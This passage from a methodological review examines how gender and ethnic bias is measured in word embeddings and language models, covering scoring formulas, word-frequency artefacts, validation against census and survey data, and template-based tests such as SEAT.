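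That conclusion may be too sceptical, because it rests on whether separate intervals overlap, which the paper calls a crude approximation. The model could instead give an interval for the difference between associated and different stereotypes. Every stereotype word occurs on both sides of this comparison. For example, "greedy" is an associated-stereotype word for "rabbi" and a different-stereotype word for "church". Effects peculiar to one word therefore largely cancel out, so the difference may be more certain than the two separate intervals suggest.

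The intervals for comparisons with the control words are probably too narrow. The model has a term for each group word but none for each stereotype word, so it treats the 15 distances involving "greedy" as 15 separate pieces of evidence about stereotypes. By Clark's argument, the model would also need a term for each stereotype word, with these terms drawn from their own distribution. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak checked that the model's predictions had about the right spread, but that check can't show whether the errors for a single stereotype word are correlated.

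## The scoring formula and word frequency

Changing the scoring formula is as easy as redrawing the words, since the vectors stay the same. Researchers therefore often cite agreement between two formulas as a sign that a finding is robust, but this agreement is informative only if the formulas could have disagreed.

### Distance and cosine

Garg and colleagues compared their distance score with a cosine version for eight combinations of vectors, target words and groups. The correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.973, for occupations with White and Asian surnames in Google News, to 0.999. They conclude that the choice between distance and cosine makes no difference.

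This result was almost certain in advance. For vectors of length 1, distance and cosine carry the same information, and although the group averages are shorter than 1, both versions use the same averages. If $x=\vec m\cdot\vec v_2-\vec m\cdot\vec v_1$ is the cosine score of a target word $m$, the distance score is

$$\lVert\vec m-\vec v_1\rVert-\lVert\vec m-\vec v_2\rVert=\frac{2x+\lVert\vec v_1\rVert^2-\lVert\vec v_2\rVert^2}{\lVert\vec m-\vec v_1\rVert+\lVert\vec m-\vec v_2\rVert}.$$

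The lengths of the group vectors are the same for every target word, and the denominator varies little. With group vectors of length 0.7 and dot products between 0 and 0.3, the denominator stays between about 1.9 and 2.4. The distance score is therefore close to a linear function of the cosine score, whatever the text contains. Even random vectors would give a correlation above 0.999 between the two scores, so a high correlation follows from the algebra and is not evidence that a stereotype is real. A correlation also can't detect a shift in the zero point.

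### High correlations with low agreement

Du and colleagues compared formulas that differ more: the cosine association, RIPA and the neighbourhood bias metric. They found generally low agreement and suggest that the formulas may measure very different aspects of gender bias. Yet target-word scores correlate at 0.92 between the cosine association and RIPA, 0.90 between the cosine association and the neighbourhood metric, and 0.84 between RIPA and the neighbourhood metric.

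Both results can hold because Du and colleagues measure agreement with an intraclass correlation:

$$\mathrm{ICC}(3,1)=\frac{R-E}{R+(s-1)E}.$$

Each target word has a table with a row for each base pair and a column for each formula. In the coefficient, $s$ is the number of formulas, and $R$ and $E$ are the mean squares for the rows and the remainder. The coefficient equals the average covariance between formulas divided by their average variance. It doesn't fall if one formula's scores are all higher by the same amount, but it does fall if one formula spreads its scores more widely. Suppose a word scores 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 with three base pairs under one formula, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 under another. The correlation is 1, but the coefficient is 0.20.

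The three formulas have different scales. The neighbourhood metric runs from −1 to 1, cosine associations are usually much smaller, and RIPA scores grow with the length of the word's vector. If every formula's scores had the same spread, the coefficient would equal the average correlation. The three published correlations average 0.89, which is good agreement by the usual rule of thumb.

It therefore matters whether Du and colleagues standardised the scores first. They write that formulas should agree in sign and "normalised magnitude", but describe no standardising step and refer readers to the code for the exact calculation. Anyone citing the low agreement should check the code first.

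Another possible reason is that the correlations compare target words, whereas the coefficient for a single target word compares base pairs. All three formulas could place "nurse" nearer to women than "engineer" is, but give different results for whether "nurse" scores higher with she and he or with woman and man. This can't be the whole explanation, because agreement was also low in the tables for single base pairs, where the rows are target words. Differences in scale seem a more likely explanation. The choice between SGNS and GloVe accounts for 43% of the variance in agreement, and the features of individual words for only 6%. Scale could produce this pattern too, since the two algorithms give vectors of different lengths and RIPA doesn't adjust for length.

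Standardising the scores would not make the formulas interchangeable. If scores are normally distributed around zero, two formulas whose scores correlate at 0.84 still give opposite directions of bias for about 18% of words.

### The case for leaving vectors unnormalised

RIPA keeps vectors at their original length, and Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this makes it more valid than the cosine association. SGNS and GloVe fit vectors whose dot products reproduce co-occurrence statistics. The cosine association scales every vector to length 1, which discards information needed to recover those statistics.

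They call a word unbiased with respect to a base pair $(x,y)$ if the table of co-occurrence statistics has the same entry for the word with $x$ as with $y$. In vectors without errors, this means that $\vec w\cdot\vec x=\vec w\cdot\vec y$. RIPA is then zero, but the cosine association is

$$\frac{\vec w\cdot\vec x}{\lVert\vec w\rVert}\left(\frac{1}{\lVert\vec x\rVert}-\frac{1}{\lVert\vec y\rVert}\right),$$

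which is zero only if $\vec x$ and $\vec y$ are equally long or the dot product happens to be zero. For example, let a word's vector have length 5 and a dot product of 2 with both "she" and "he". If "she" has length 4 and "he" length 5, the cosines are 0.10 and 0.08. The word seems to lean towards women by 0.02, although its co-occurrence statistics are the same for both.

The length of a word's vector depends partly on how common the word is. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite evidence that the squared length is a linear function of the logarithm of the word's frequency. The cosine association, and WEAT with it, therefore assumes that the group words are equally frequent. Ethayarajh and colleagues think the problem often goes unnoticed for gender because words like "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most corpora.

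Word counts from English Wikipedia don't support this. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) lists the counts for its group words. The table pairs most of these words and adds the ratio of each pair's counts.

| Base pair | Word for women | Word for men | Men's count divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
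| she, he | 3,517,570 | 11,815,189 | 3.4 |
| her, his | 3,720,408 | 9,603,118 | 2.6 |
| woman, man | 236,954 | 443,881 | 1.9 |
| daughter, son | 294,043 | 541,828 | 1.8 |
| sister, brother | 179,511 | 287,544 | 1.6 |
| girl, boy | 141,616 | 124,326 | 0.9 |
| female, male | 282,159 | 181,471 | 0.6 |

RIPA avoids this problem, but its interpretation depends on vectors that reproduce the corpus without error. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this with SGNS vectors of Wikipedia by comparing each word's actual RIPA score with the score that the co-occurrence counts predict. For 200 neutral words, the average absolute score was 0.119, close to the predicted 0.125. For 68 stereotyped words it was 0.450, against a predicted 0.253, and for 164 words that are gendered by definition it was 0.522, against a predicted 0.231. The predictions use two estimated constants, but errors in those constants would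 distort all three groups, so they can't explain why only two are inflated.

They attribute the inflation to second-order similarity, which means that words that share contexts end up close together even if they seldom occur together. "Nurse" leans towards women by 0.190 in the counts but by 1.047 in the vectors. "Architect" changes direction, from 0.063 towards women in the counts to 0.162 towards men in the vectors. A RIPA score is therefore only a rough guide to the log ratio it is supposed to represent.

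The size of a target word's RIPA score also depends on the length of its vector, so a ranking of occupations by RIPA may partly reflect how common they are. With GloVe, the score also includes the constants that the algorithm fits for each word. This score means the same as an SGNS score only if those constants equal the logarithms of the words' counts, which is a conjecture.

### How frequency affects direction

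Scaling vectors to length 1 removes differences in length, but frequency affects their direction too. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) took 100 words from each frequency range, scaled their vectors to length 1 and computed the principal components. The two strongest components were closely related to frequency, so common and rare words lay in different regions of the space.

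A simple model shows how this can produce a bias score. Suppose each word $w$ has a component $a_w$ along a shared "frequency direction", positive for common words and negative for rare ones. The cosine association of $w$ with women then contains the term

$$a_w\,(a_{\text{she}}-a_{\text{he}}).$$

Because "he" is more common than "she", the bracketed term is negative. Common target words therefore seem to lean towards men and rare ones towards women, regardless of how they are used in the text.

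The usual robustness checks can miss this kind of error. Replacing she and he with woman and man, or with daughter and son, leaves the sign of the bracket unchanged. So does switching to another algorithm whose vectors also encode frequency. A researcher could try dozens of specifications, find the same lean towards men in all of them, and still have measured only how common the words are. In Wikipedia, girl and boy or female and male would be a better check, because the female word in each pair is more common.

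### Scores from shuffled text

To test whether bias scores depend on frequency, Valentini and colleagues trained SGNS and GloVe on the April 2021 English Wikipedia, which has about 1.7 billion words. They used eight group words for each gender to compute the cosine association of every word that occurred at least 100 times, then sorted these roughly 222,000 words by frequency. Common words were more associated with men on average with both algorithms, and rare words were more associated with women with GloVe.

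Valentini and colleagues tested whether common words lean towards men because they really have more to do with men. They put all the words of Wikipedia in random order, trained new vectors, and repeated this with five different shuffles. A shuffled text has the same word counts as the original but no real associations, so any systematic bias must come from the method. The lean towards men still grew with frequency under both algorithms, and rare words again leaned towards women under GloVe. The effect was large for words that occurred about 10,000 times or more. These words make up only 5% of the vocabulary, but they probably include many of the words on researchers' lists.

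"Large" here refers to an effect size, the average score in a frequency range divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Scores vary less in shuffled text because the words have no real associations, and averaging over five shuffles reduces the variation further. With such a small standard deviation, even a small shift in the average score can give a large effect size. The experiment shows that the artefact exists, but not how large it is compared with a genuine stereotype in ordinary text.

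The same pattern appears in two pretrained embeddings that Garg and colleagues used. In the GloVe vectors from Wikipedia and newswire, roughly the 3,000 most common words lean towards men and less common words lean towards women. This may help explain why occupations with equal numbers of women and men seemed to lean towards women in those vectors. In the Google News vectors, only the 100 most common words lean strongly towards men, and few, if any, of them are occupations.

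Changing the training settings doesn't remove the problem. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion*, Valentini and colleagues trained SGNS, GloVe and fastText on shuffled text with 78 combinations of settings, such as the window size and the number of negative words. In every case, the similarity between two words depended on their frequencies. This was still true when they replaced the cosine with a Euclidean distance, so the formula of Garg and colleagues doesn't avoid the problem. They didn't test SVD embeddings.

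### Thinning out one group word

In the same study, Valentini and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the frequency of a group word. They removed random Wikipedia sentences containing "he" until the word occurred one million, 100,000 or 10,000 times instead of 11.8 million, while "she" stayed at more than three million. They scored 4,384 words with "she" and "he" as the only base pair. Random removal shouldn't change the kinds of contexts "he" appears in, so a good measure should give roughly the same scores at each frequency.

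The scores changed most with GloVe. Common target words moved towards whichever of the two group words was more frequent, and rare target words moved towards the less frequent one. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" scored as more male than "wrestler". With fastText, every word eventually scored as female as "he" became rarer. With SGNS, only the scores of common words changed much. Making "she" rarer instead gave similar results for GloVe and SGNS but not for fastText, and Valentini and colleagues have no explanation for the difference.

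At the lowest setting, "she" is more than 300 times as common as "he", a far higher ratio than in any ordinary corpus. The reversals are therefore a poor guide to how wrong a typical gender score is. Differences of that size are more plausible between the names of a majority and those of a small minority. The experiment gave similar results for "African" and "European" and for "rich" and "poor".

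### Name frequency and regional racial bias

van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, found a case where frequency seems to have produced a substantive result. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. Few areas had enough text for separate training, so they first trained word2vec's CBOW algorithm on a mixed sample from all areas, then continued the training with 500,000 tweets from one area at a time. For each area, they used WEAT to measure how much closer European-American names were to pleasant words than African-American names were, and averaged the result over five repetitions.

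They then related these scores to five other measures of racial attitudes or segregation. Implicit bias is measured by reaction-time tests and explicit bias by ratings of warmth towards each group, while the next two measures come from surveys of White respondents. The table gives standardised slopes, with asterisks marking those significant at the 5% level. The standard controls include poverty, population, education and region.

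| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Black share of names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

With standard controls, all five links are significant. A researcher who looked only at implicit and explicit bias would probably have published those two links as a success. The other three have the wrong sign, because areas with more racial resentment appear less biased in their tweets. In the last row, van Loon and colleagues control only for the share of name occurrences that are African-American names, and none of the links remains significant.

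They explain this with two facts about frequency. Writers use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings place words of similar frequency near each other. Rare names therefore end up closer to unpleasant words. In areas with few Black residents, African-American names are rare on Twitter, so WEAT gives a high anti-Black score even if people there don't write about Black people more negatively.

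This explanation is plausible, but the regressions are weaker evidence for it than van Loon and colleagues suggest when they call the score a complete artefact. The slope for segregation is no longer significant after the last control, but it may not be zero. It is −0.12, and with 214 areas its 95% interval extends to at least −0.25. Name frequency is also correlated with the size of the Black population, which may itself influence how people write about Black Americans, so controlling for name frequency could remove some real bias along with the artefact. A stronger test would delete occurrences of the names until their proportions were the same in every area, and then retrain the vectors.

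In the comparison by Lauscher and Glavaš, the same racial test on Wikipedia gave a strong effect with GloVe and none with CBOW or fastText. Frequency may also help explain this difference, because GloVe showed the strongest distortion in the thinning experiment and many of the names in the test are rare. However, van Loon and colleagues used CBOW, so frequency can affect that algorithm too.

### Frequency and the historical trends

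Word frequency probably doesn't explain the correlation between bias scores and census data in Garg and colleagues. It could do so only if it varied with women's share of an occupation, and there is no obvious reason why common job titles should be the ones held by men.

Their trends are more vulnerable to changes in word frequency. If American books mentioned women more often relative to men after the 1960s, the gap in frequency between the female and male word lists would shrink, and common words would seem to move towards women even if writers described women no differently. That could explain part of the movement in occupations.

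Word frequency might also explain the declining link between Asian surnames and outsider adjectives. If the surnames became more common relative to White surnames, their vectors could have moved away from rare, negative words like "venomous" and "barbaric". Garg and colleagues plot the average frequency of each list and show that the names in each list stay about equally close together, but neither check tests this explanation. A direct test would repeat the analysis with adjectives that are equally rare but not insulting. If the association between these adjectives and Asian surnames also declined, frequency would be a likely cause.

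### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to choose word lists of similar frequency. Valentini and colleagues expect that frequency will then have no systematic effect on the sign of the score. But English has no pronoun for women as common as "he", and a list without pronouns consists largely of words for family members and children. Lists matched for frequency in one decade may also differ in the next. Even when two lists have the same average frequency, individual words can be much rarer or more common than others. "Hers", for example, occurs only 5,706 times in Wikipedia.

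Researchers can instead balance the text by deleting or duplicating documents before training. This works for one base pair, but balancing several words at once is difficult because deleting a sentence with "he" may also delete "son" or "wife". Balancing also requires the original corpus, so researchers cannot use it on Google News and other embeddings released without their training text.

Shuffling the corpus gives a baseline for any combination of lists, algorithm and formula. If a pattern also appears in the shuffled text, it is not evidence of a stereotype. Subtracting each word's shuffled score from its real score may correct too much, because the artefact need not be the same size in both. Shuffled text has no real associations to fit, so frequency becomes the main source of differences between vectors. The baseline is therefore better for detecting the artefact than for removing it.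 Training SGNS on Wikipedia took Valentini and colleagues about two hours per pass through the text on a desktop computer, and a decade of COHA should take less time because it is far smaller.

Adding word frequency to a regression doesn't require retraining the embeddings. Garg and colleagues did this when they compared adjective scores with survey ratings, and word counts had no significant effect in any of the four regressions (the lowest p-value was 0.13). This is mildly reassuring, but they used raw counts, so a few very common adjectives dominate the estimate. Logarithms would work better because the distortion grows with each tenfold change in frequency. Controlling for the frequency of the target words also doesn't correct for changes in how common the group words are. Comparisons across decades or regions need to include the relative frequency of the group words in the regression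 as well, although this may remove real differences, as van Loon and colleagues' study illustrates.

A more radical option is to do without embeddings. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, propose a score based on pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,A)-\mathrm{PMI}(w,B)=\log\frac{p(w|A)}{p(w|B)}.$$

With $A$ for women and $B$ for men, this formula compares how often a word occurs near any word for women and near any word for men. The result is the log ratio that RIPA would measure in vectors without errors, but calculated directly from the counts. In Wikipedia, "nurse" scores 1.316, so it is 3.7 times as likely to occur near words for women as near words for men. Because the formula divides by how common each group is, the score should not depend on group frequency. In both real and shuffled text, the score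 showed no clear trend with word frequency, only a slight lean towards men at all frequencies.

The score also comes with a simple standard error, approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{f_A}+\frac{1}{f_B}},$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the numbers of times the word occurs near each group. If the score for "nurse" came from 100 occurrences near words for women and 80 near words for men, the standard error would be 0.15, and the 95% interval for the ratio would run from 2.8 to 5.0. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every occurrence as independent, although one long article about a nurse can supply dozens. A document bootstrap would allow for that.

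The PMI score correlates with women's share of each occupation about as well as embedding scores do, at 0.69 compared with 0.71 for both SGNS and GloVe. Its main weakness is rare words. If a word never occurs near the words for one group, the logarithm is undefined, so researchers add a small number to the counts. Valentini and colleagues used 0.01 in their frequency study. For a word that occurs five times near words for men and never near words for women, using 0.1 instead would change the score by about 2.3, which is more than the score for "nurse".

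The word lists also need synonyms and variant forms, because PMI counts only direct co-occurrences. The score is therefore useful for checking findings about common occupations, but it does not replace embeddings well when the group words are rare surnames in a single decade of text.

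## Comparing scores with censuses and surveys

A bias score can be stable and still be wrong, because an error such as the effect of word frequency can persist across most word lists, algorithms and formulas. Data from outside the text, such as employment figures or survey ratings, can reveal such an error because they don't contain it. If two word lists both look reasonable but give different scores, a researcher has a reason to prefer the list whose scores follow the outside data much more closely.

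Noise limits how closely even a valid score can match. If $R_s$ and $R_o$ are the reliabilities of the score and the outside measure (the share of the variance in each that isn't noise), the expected correlation is

$$r=\rho\sqrt{R_sR_o},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation they would have without noise. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, even a perfect score would correlate at only 0.85. With a perfectly reliable score for the wrong thing, $\rho$ can be 0, and more stability won't raise it.

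### Employment figures and stereotypes

For 44 occupations, Garg and colleagues had both census data on who does each job and ratings of how stereotypically male or female people consider it. People on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, had given these ratings for Bolukbasi's study.

In the Google News vectors, these ratings explain 65.5% of the variance in bias scores, and women's share of the jobs explains 45.2%. Together they explain 66.9%, but only the ratings are significant in the joint model ($p<10^{-5}$, against $p=0.20$ for the census share). Garg and colleagues conclude that the scores follow human stereotypes more closely than actual employment.

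This comparison is some of the study's best evidence that the scores measure stereotypes, but the joint model makes that evidence look stronger than it is. The ratings and the census shares correlate at 0.73, so the data can't separate their effects well. The bias scores correlate at 0.81 with the ratings and 0.67 with the census shares, and a test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.05. The census shares are also a noisy measure of the jobs in the text, since they date from 2015 and merge several job titles into one word. Because the two predictors overlap, this noise makes the ratings look more important.

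Garg and colleagues also removed the part of each bias score and each rating that the census predicts, and correlated what was left. They report a correlation of 0.811. Their own joint regression implies a lower figure,

$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2+\mathrm{df}}}=\frac{5.179}{\sqrt{5.179^2+41}}=0.63,$$

where $t$ is the test statistic for the ratings and df the degrees of freedom. The printed value is almost the same as the correlation before the subtraction, 0.809, so it may come from the wrong columns. A correlation of 0.63 still means that the scores and the ratings share something that employment doesn't explain.

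Not every departure from the census is a stereotype. In the larger set of 66 occupations, "sailor" and "judge" are among the ten that lean furthest towards women relative to their census shares, and few people would call either job stereotypically feminine. The appendix prints the same intercept, −0.127, for three different regressions. That value fits only the regression that predicts ratings from the census, so the tables don't show whether jobs that people consider neutral get neutral bias scores.

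### Ethnic groups

The match with the census is weaker for ethnicity. Using surnames and the 2010 census, Garg and colleagues found an $r^2$ of 0.279 for Hispanic Americans and 0.065 for Asian Americans, each compared with White Americans. The Asian result is barely significant ($p=0.041$), and the 95% interval for its correlation runs from about 0.01 to 0.47.

The table compares these results with the gender result. The spread is the standard deviation of the census figure across occupations, in percentage points, and the scatter is the standard deviation of the scores around the fitted line. Both can be calculated from the printed regression output.

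| Comparison | Occupations | Spread of census figure | Slope per 100 points | Scatter | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 66 | 47 | 0.073 | 0.035 | 0.499 |
| Hispanic and White | 64 | 21 | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.279 |
| Asian and White | 64 | 12 | 0.060 | 0.027 | 0.065 |

The slopes are similar, and the scores scatter less around the line for both ethnic groups than for gender. The main difference is how much each group's share of workers varies between occupations. Some jobs employ almost only women and others almost only men, but Asian Americans are a small minority in nearly every occupation. If the ethnic shares varied as much as the gender shares, and their slopes and scatter stayed the same, $r^2$ would be about 0.67 for Hispanic and 0.53 for Asian Americans. The low values are therefore not good evidence that surnames work worse than gender words, though they do mean that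 the scores can hardly be used to distinguish real occupations by their share of Asian workers.

The sign of the Asian score means very little, because on the fitted line an occupation with no Asian workers would score 0.049, a lean towards Asian surnames. Garg and colleagues leave the ethnic intercepts out of their main discussion because the intercepts are hard to interpret.

For adjectives, Garg and colleagues used the Princeton trilogy, three surveys published in 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which Princeton students chose the traits they considered typical of various ethnic groups. The percentage of students who linked a trait with Chinese people explains 14.6% of the variance in that trait's closeness to Chinese surnames ($p=0.023$), but the 35 data points include the same traits at different dates, so they are not independent. Changes in the percentages between 1933 and 1969 explain 47.2%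 of the variance in changes in closeness, but with only 12 traits, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.19 to 0.90. The students were a narrow group whose views may have differed from those in American books.

### Traits and animal names

Zhang and colleagues used the scores to predict the gender of words whose gender is already known. One list had 58 forms of traits from the Bem Sex-Role Inventory, 27 masculine and 31 feminine. The other had 13 pairs of animal names, such as "hen" and "rooster". They used the Google News vectors and used kappa to measure agreement.

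Averaged over ten base pairs, kappa for traits was between 0.17 and 0.19, depending on the formula. For animals it was 0.42 with the cosine association, 0.35 with RIPA and 0.15 with the neighbourhood metric. The text gives the overall range as 0.17 to 0.42, which leaves out the 0.15. A kappa of 0.42 means that 71% of the animal names got the right gender, and a kappa of 0.17 means that about 59% of the traits did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

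The averages hide large differences between base pairs, as these results for the cosine association show.

| Base pair | Traits | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| she, he | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| mother, father | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| woman, man | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| girl, boy | −0.08 | 0.54 |
| female, male | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Here the outside data help to choose between word pairs. "Woman" and "man" predict the personality traits little better than chance, even though they seem an obvious choice for measuring stereotypes about personality. "She" and "he" do reasonably well on both the trait and animal lists. The data don't settle whether to use "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", because the pair that does better on traits does worse on animals, and differences of 0.1 are well within chance for lists this short.

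Both tests are harder to pass than they appear. "Lion", "dog" and "duck" can refer to animals of either sex, "drone" can also mean an aircraft, and "queen" usually refers to a person. The trait list comes from 1970s judgements about which qualities were desirable in men and women, and these are not quite the same as the qualities people associate with them. Zhang and colleagues also count only whether each score falls on the correct side of zero. Testing whether "lioness" scores as more female than "lion" would remove any offset the two words share.

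### Surveys of many kinds of meaning

Surveys can cover more than jobs. For *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) asked 398 Americans on Mechanical Turk to rate 59 items from 0 to 100 on scales for gender, race and class. For example, respondents rated how feminine or masculine a steak is. The items came from seven areas, including occupations, foods, sports and music. For each scale, the researchers averaged the differences between the vectors for opposite words, such as "man" and "woman", and measured how far each item lay along the resulting direction. The gender scores from the Google News vectors had a correlation of 0.88 with the survey ratings.

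That figure probably overstates how well the method works on an ordinary word list. Kozlowski and colleagues chose items that would vary widely on the scales, and one of the seven areas was first names, most of which have an obvious gender. If the items had varied half as much, with the same scatter, a correlation of 0.88 would fall to 0.68. The journal version, *The Geometry of Culture* (2019), applies the method to books from the whole twentieth century, but a survey of living people can't show that it works equally well for 1910.

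Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, tested how much the analyst's choices matter. They chose 57 words for kinds of people, such as "judge", "thug" and "toddler", and had 247 respondents rate them on 17 dimensions, including age, gender, race, goodness and power. They added three earlier sets of ratings, then compared all four sets with scores computed from 12 pretrained embeddings using several word lists and formulas.

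Correlations averaged 0.32 and depended more on what the researchers measured than on their method. The choice of embedding could lower the correlation by up to 0.35, while the formula made little difference. The word list usually made little difference too, but for gender, replacing "she" and "he" with the words on the survey's own scale ("Always male" to "Always female") lowered the correlation by about 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also found poor results for "female" and "male". Both words are common in technical descriptions of people and animals, which may make them a poor guide to social stereotypes.

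Scores matched the survey well for gender but not for race. Most of the difference between dimensions again comes from how much the average ratings varied along each one, which correlated at 0.91 with accuracy. Joseph and Morgan point out that a list of people with strong racial associations and weak gender ones might reverse the result. Single beliefs followed a similar pattern, with almost perfect rankings for the most extreme ones and unreliable rankings near the middle. An embedding is therefore better evidence that people see thugs as bad than that they see one ordinary profession as slightly more feminine than another.

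Comparing these studies requires knowing whether each figure is $r$ or $r^2$. Joseph and Morgan quote Garg and colleagues' correlations for gender and ethnicity as 0.65 and 0.15, but those are $r^2$ values. The correlations are 0.81 and 0.38.

### Bias in applications

Engineers often use association scores to predict whether software built on an embedding will treat groups differently. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, using WEAT and two kinds of program, one that works out which person a pronoun refers to and one that detects hate speech. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors and made them more or less biased, either by removing up to 5% of the training text or by moving the vectors after training. Each time, they measured the WEAT effect size and how much the program's accuracy differed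 between groups.

WEAT scores clearly correlated with bias in applications only for the pronoun task with word2vec, and that correlation was moderate. With fastText there was no significant correlation. For English hate speech, adjusting the vectors produced a positive correlation between WEAT scores and the share of hateful posts that the program caught, while changing the text produced a negative one. The Spanish tests, which covered bias against women and migrants, showed no consistent link.

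Some of this may be due to the word lists. The WEAT lists contrast mathematics with the arts, for example, while the pronoun task concerns jobs such as physician and secretary. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the experiment with words taken from each program's test data and found moderate to high correlations for some measures of application bias, but little or no correlation for others. Mismatched lists therefore explain some of the earlier failures, but not all. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports the same problem in research on language models, where bias scores change but the software's behaviour does not.

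This is a serious problem for anyone who uses WEAT to certify software as fair. It matters less in historical research, where researchers study what a text associates with a group. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still recommend such scores for describing bias in human writing.

### Choosing a list without circular reasoning

A researcher who uses outside data to choose a word list can't use the same data to test how good that list is. Suppose a researcher tries 20 unrelated lists on 64 occupations, and none has any true correlation with the census. The best list will show a correlation of about 0.24 on average, close to the 0.26 that Garg and colleagues found for Asian surnames. Real lists overlap, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of lists and shrinks with the number of occupations. Garg and colleagues write that they did not tune their lists, so this objection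 doesn't apply to their result.

Joseph and Morgan report that embeddings rank 74.9% of the beliefs in their new survey correctly. As they acknowledge, however, they first picked the combination of embedding, words and formula that correlated best with the survey for each dimension, then measured ranking accuracy on the same survey. Kozlowski and colleagues similarly warn that weighting each word pair to match the 59-item survey would always improve the fit, even if the weights only reproduced chance features of those items.

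Taking words from the test data can also make a link look more general than it is. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a language-model bias measure that had correlated strongly with bias in applications when both used the same dataset. When the study calculated the measure on a different dataset, the correlation almost disappeared ($r^2=0.025$).

The remedy is to divide the occupations at random into two halves, pick the word list that fits one half best, and report its fit only on the other half. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses all the data. With few occupations, it is better to make five or ten parts and hold back one at a time (cross-validation), but the researcher then has to choose the list again in each round, using only the other parts. Words that share census data, such as "chemist" and "scientist", should go in the same part.

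Holding words back makes the result less precise, but a wide interval is better than a narrow one around an inflated value. A correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.41 to 0.74 with 60 occupations and about 0.31 to 0.79 with 30.

Testing new words can overturn a result. Joseph and Morgan tested the version of the Google News vectors from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed a gender direction. For the words in Bolukbasi's data, gender scores in those vectors correlated with survey ratings at only 0.05, which suggests that the removal had worked, but the correlation was 0.4 for Joseph and Morgan's own words.

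Garg and colleagues tested the line between census shares and bias scores by holding back decades rather than words. They fitted it to eight decades and used it to predict the scores in the ninth. The errors they report imply that the line explains between 6% and 26% of the variance in each decade from the 1910s to the 1980s. For the 1990s, it does worse than giving every occupation that decade's average score (a mean squared error of 0.00061 against about 0.00050), mainly because the scores had moved towards women. This weakens their claim that a given score corresponds to roughly the same share of women in every decade. The test also doesn't show how well the line would predict scores for new occupations, because largely the same occupations appear in all nine decades.

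A held-out test also can't correct for a poor choice of outside data. The word list that best fits the census is the best one for tracking employment, but it may not be the best for measuring beliefs. For a claim about stereotypes, ratings of stereotypes are a better guide to choosing the list, and they should cover the same kind of word as the claim. No such ratings exist for books from 1910, so a researcher can at best choose the list using later data and check that its words meant the same thing in 1910.

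## Contextual embeddings and language models

In the embeddings discussed so far, every word has one vector, so "secretary" has the same vector whether it means a typist or a government minister. Around 2018, researchers began to replace these embeddings with contextual language models such as ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, which compute a new vector for a word in each sentence. These vectors can distinguish the two meanings, but a bias score now depends on a list of sentences as well as a list of words.

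Researchers also have to choose which vector to use. A model processes a sentence in layers, 12 in the smaller version of BERT, and each layer gives every word a different vector. Many models split rare words into fragments, so researchers may have to combine several vectors for one name. Some methods instead use one vector for the whole sentence. Testing 12 layers, three ways of combining fragments and five sets of sentences would turn each specification for a static embedding into 180.

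### Template sentences

The first widely used method was the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapted from WEAT. SEAT puts each word from the WEAT lists into several short sentences that add little meaning, such as "This is Katie" and "Katie is here". It then takes one vector per sentence and runs WEAT on these sentence vectors in place of word vectors.

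One of their tests measures whether women's names are less associated with competence than men's. The table gives the effect sizes for single words, for the neutral templates, and for sentences about an engineer ("Katie is an engineer"). The first model averages the GloVe vectors of the words in a sentence.

| Context | GloVe average | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 1.62 | −0.28 | −0.81 |
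| Neutral templates | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Sentences about an engineer | 0.84 | 0.71 | 1.17 |

With the same names, BERT's score changes from −0.81 to 1.17. Only the second score is significant at the 1% level, and only before correction for multiple tests.

The vectors in the GloVe column don't depend on context, so the templates add no information about the names. The templates do add scatter, which halves the effect size. Yet the result becomes more significant, and is now significant after the correction, probably because the permutation test counts "This is Katie" and "Katie is here" as two pieces of evidence. Keeping all the sentences for a name together when shuffling would avoid this.

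May and colleagues also found that similar word lists gave very different results. In GPT, the p-value was 0.89 for mathematics against arts and 0.0001 for science against arts. The test is one-sided, so the first value points to an effect in the opposite direction. They concluded that their findings might not hold for other words or sentences.

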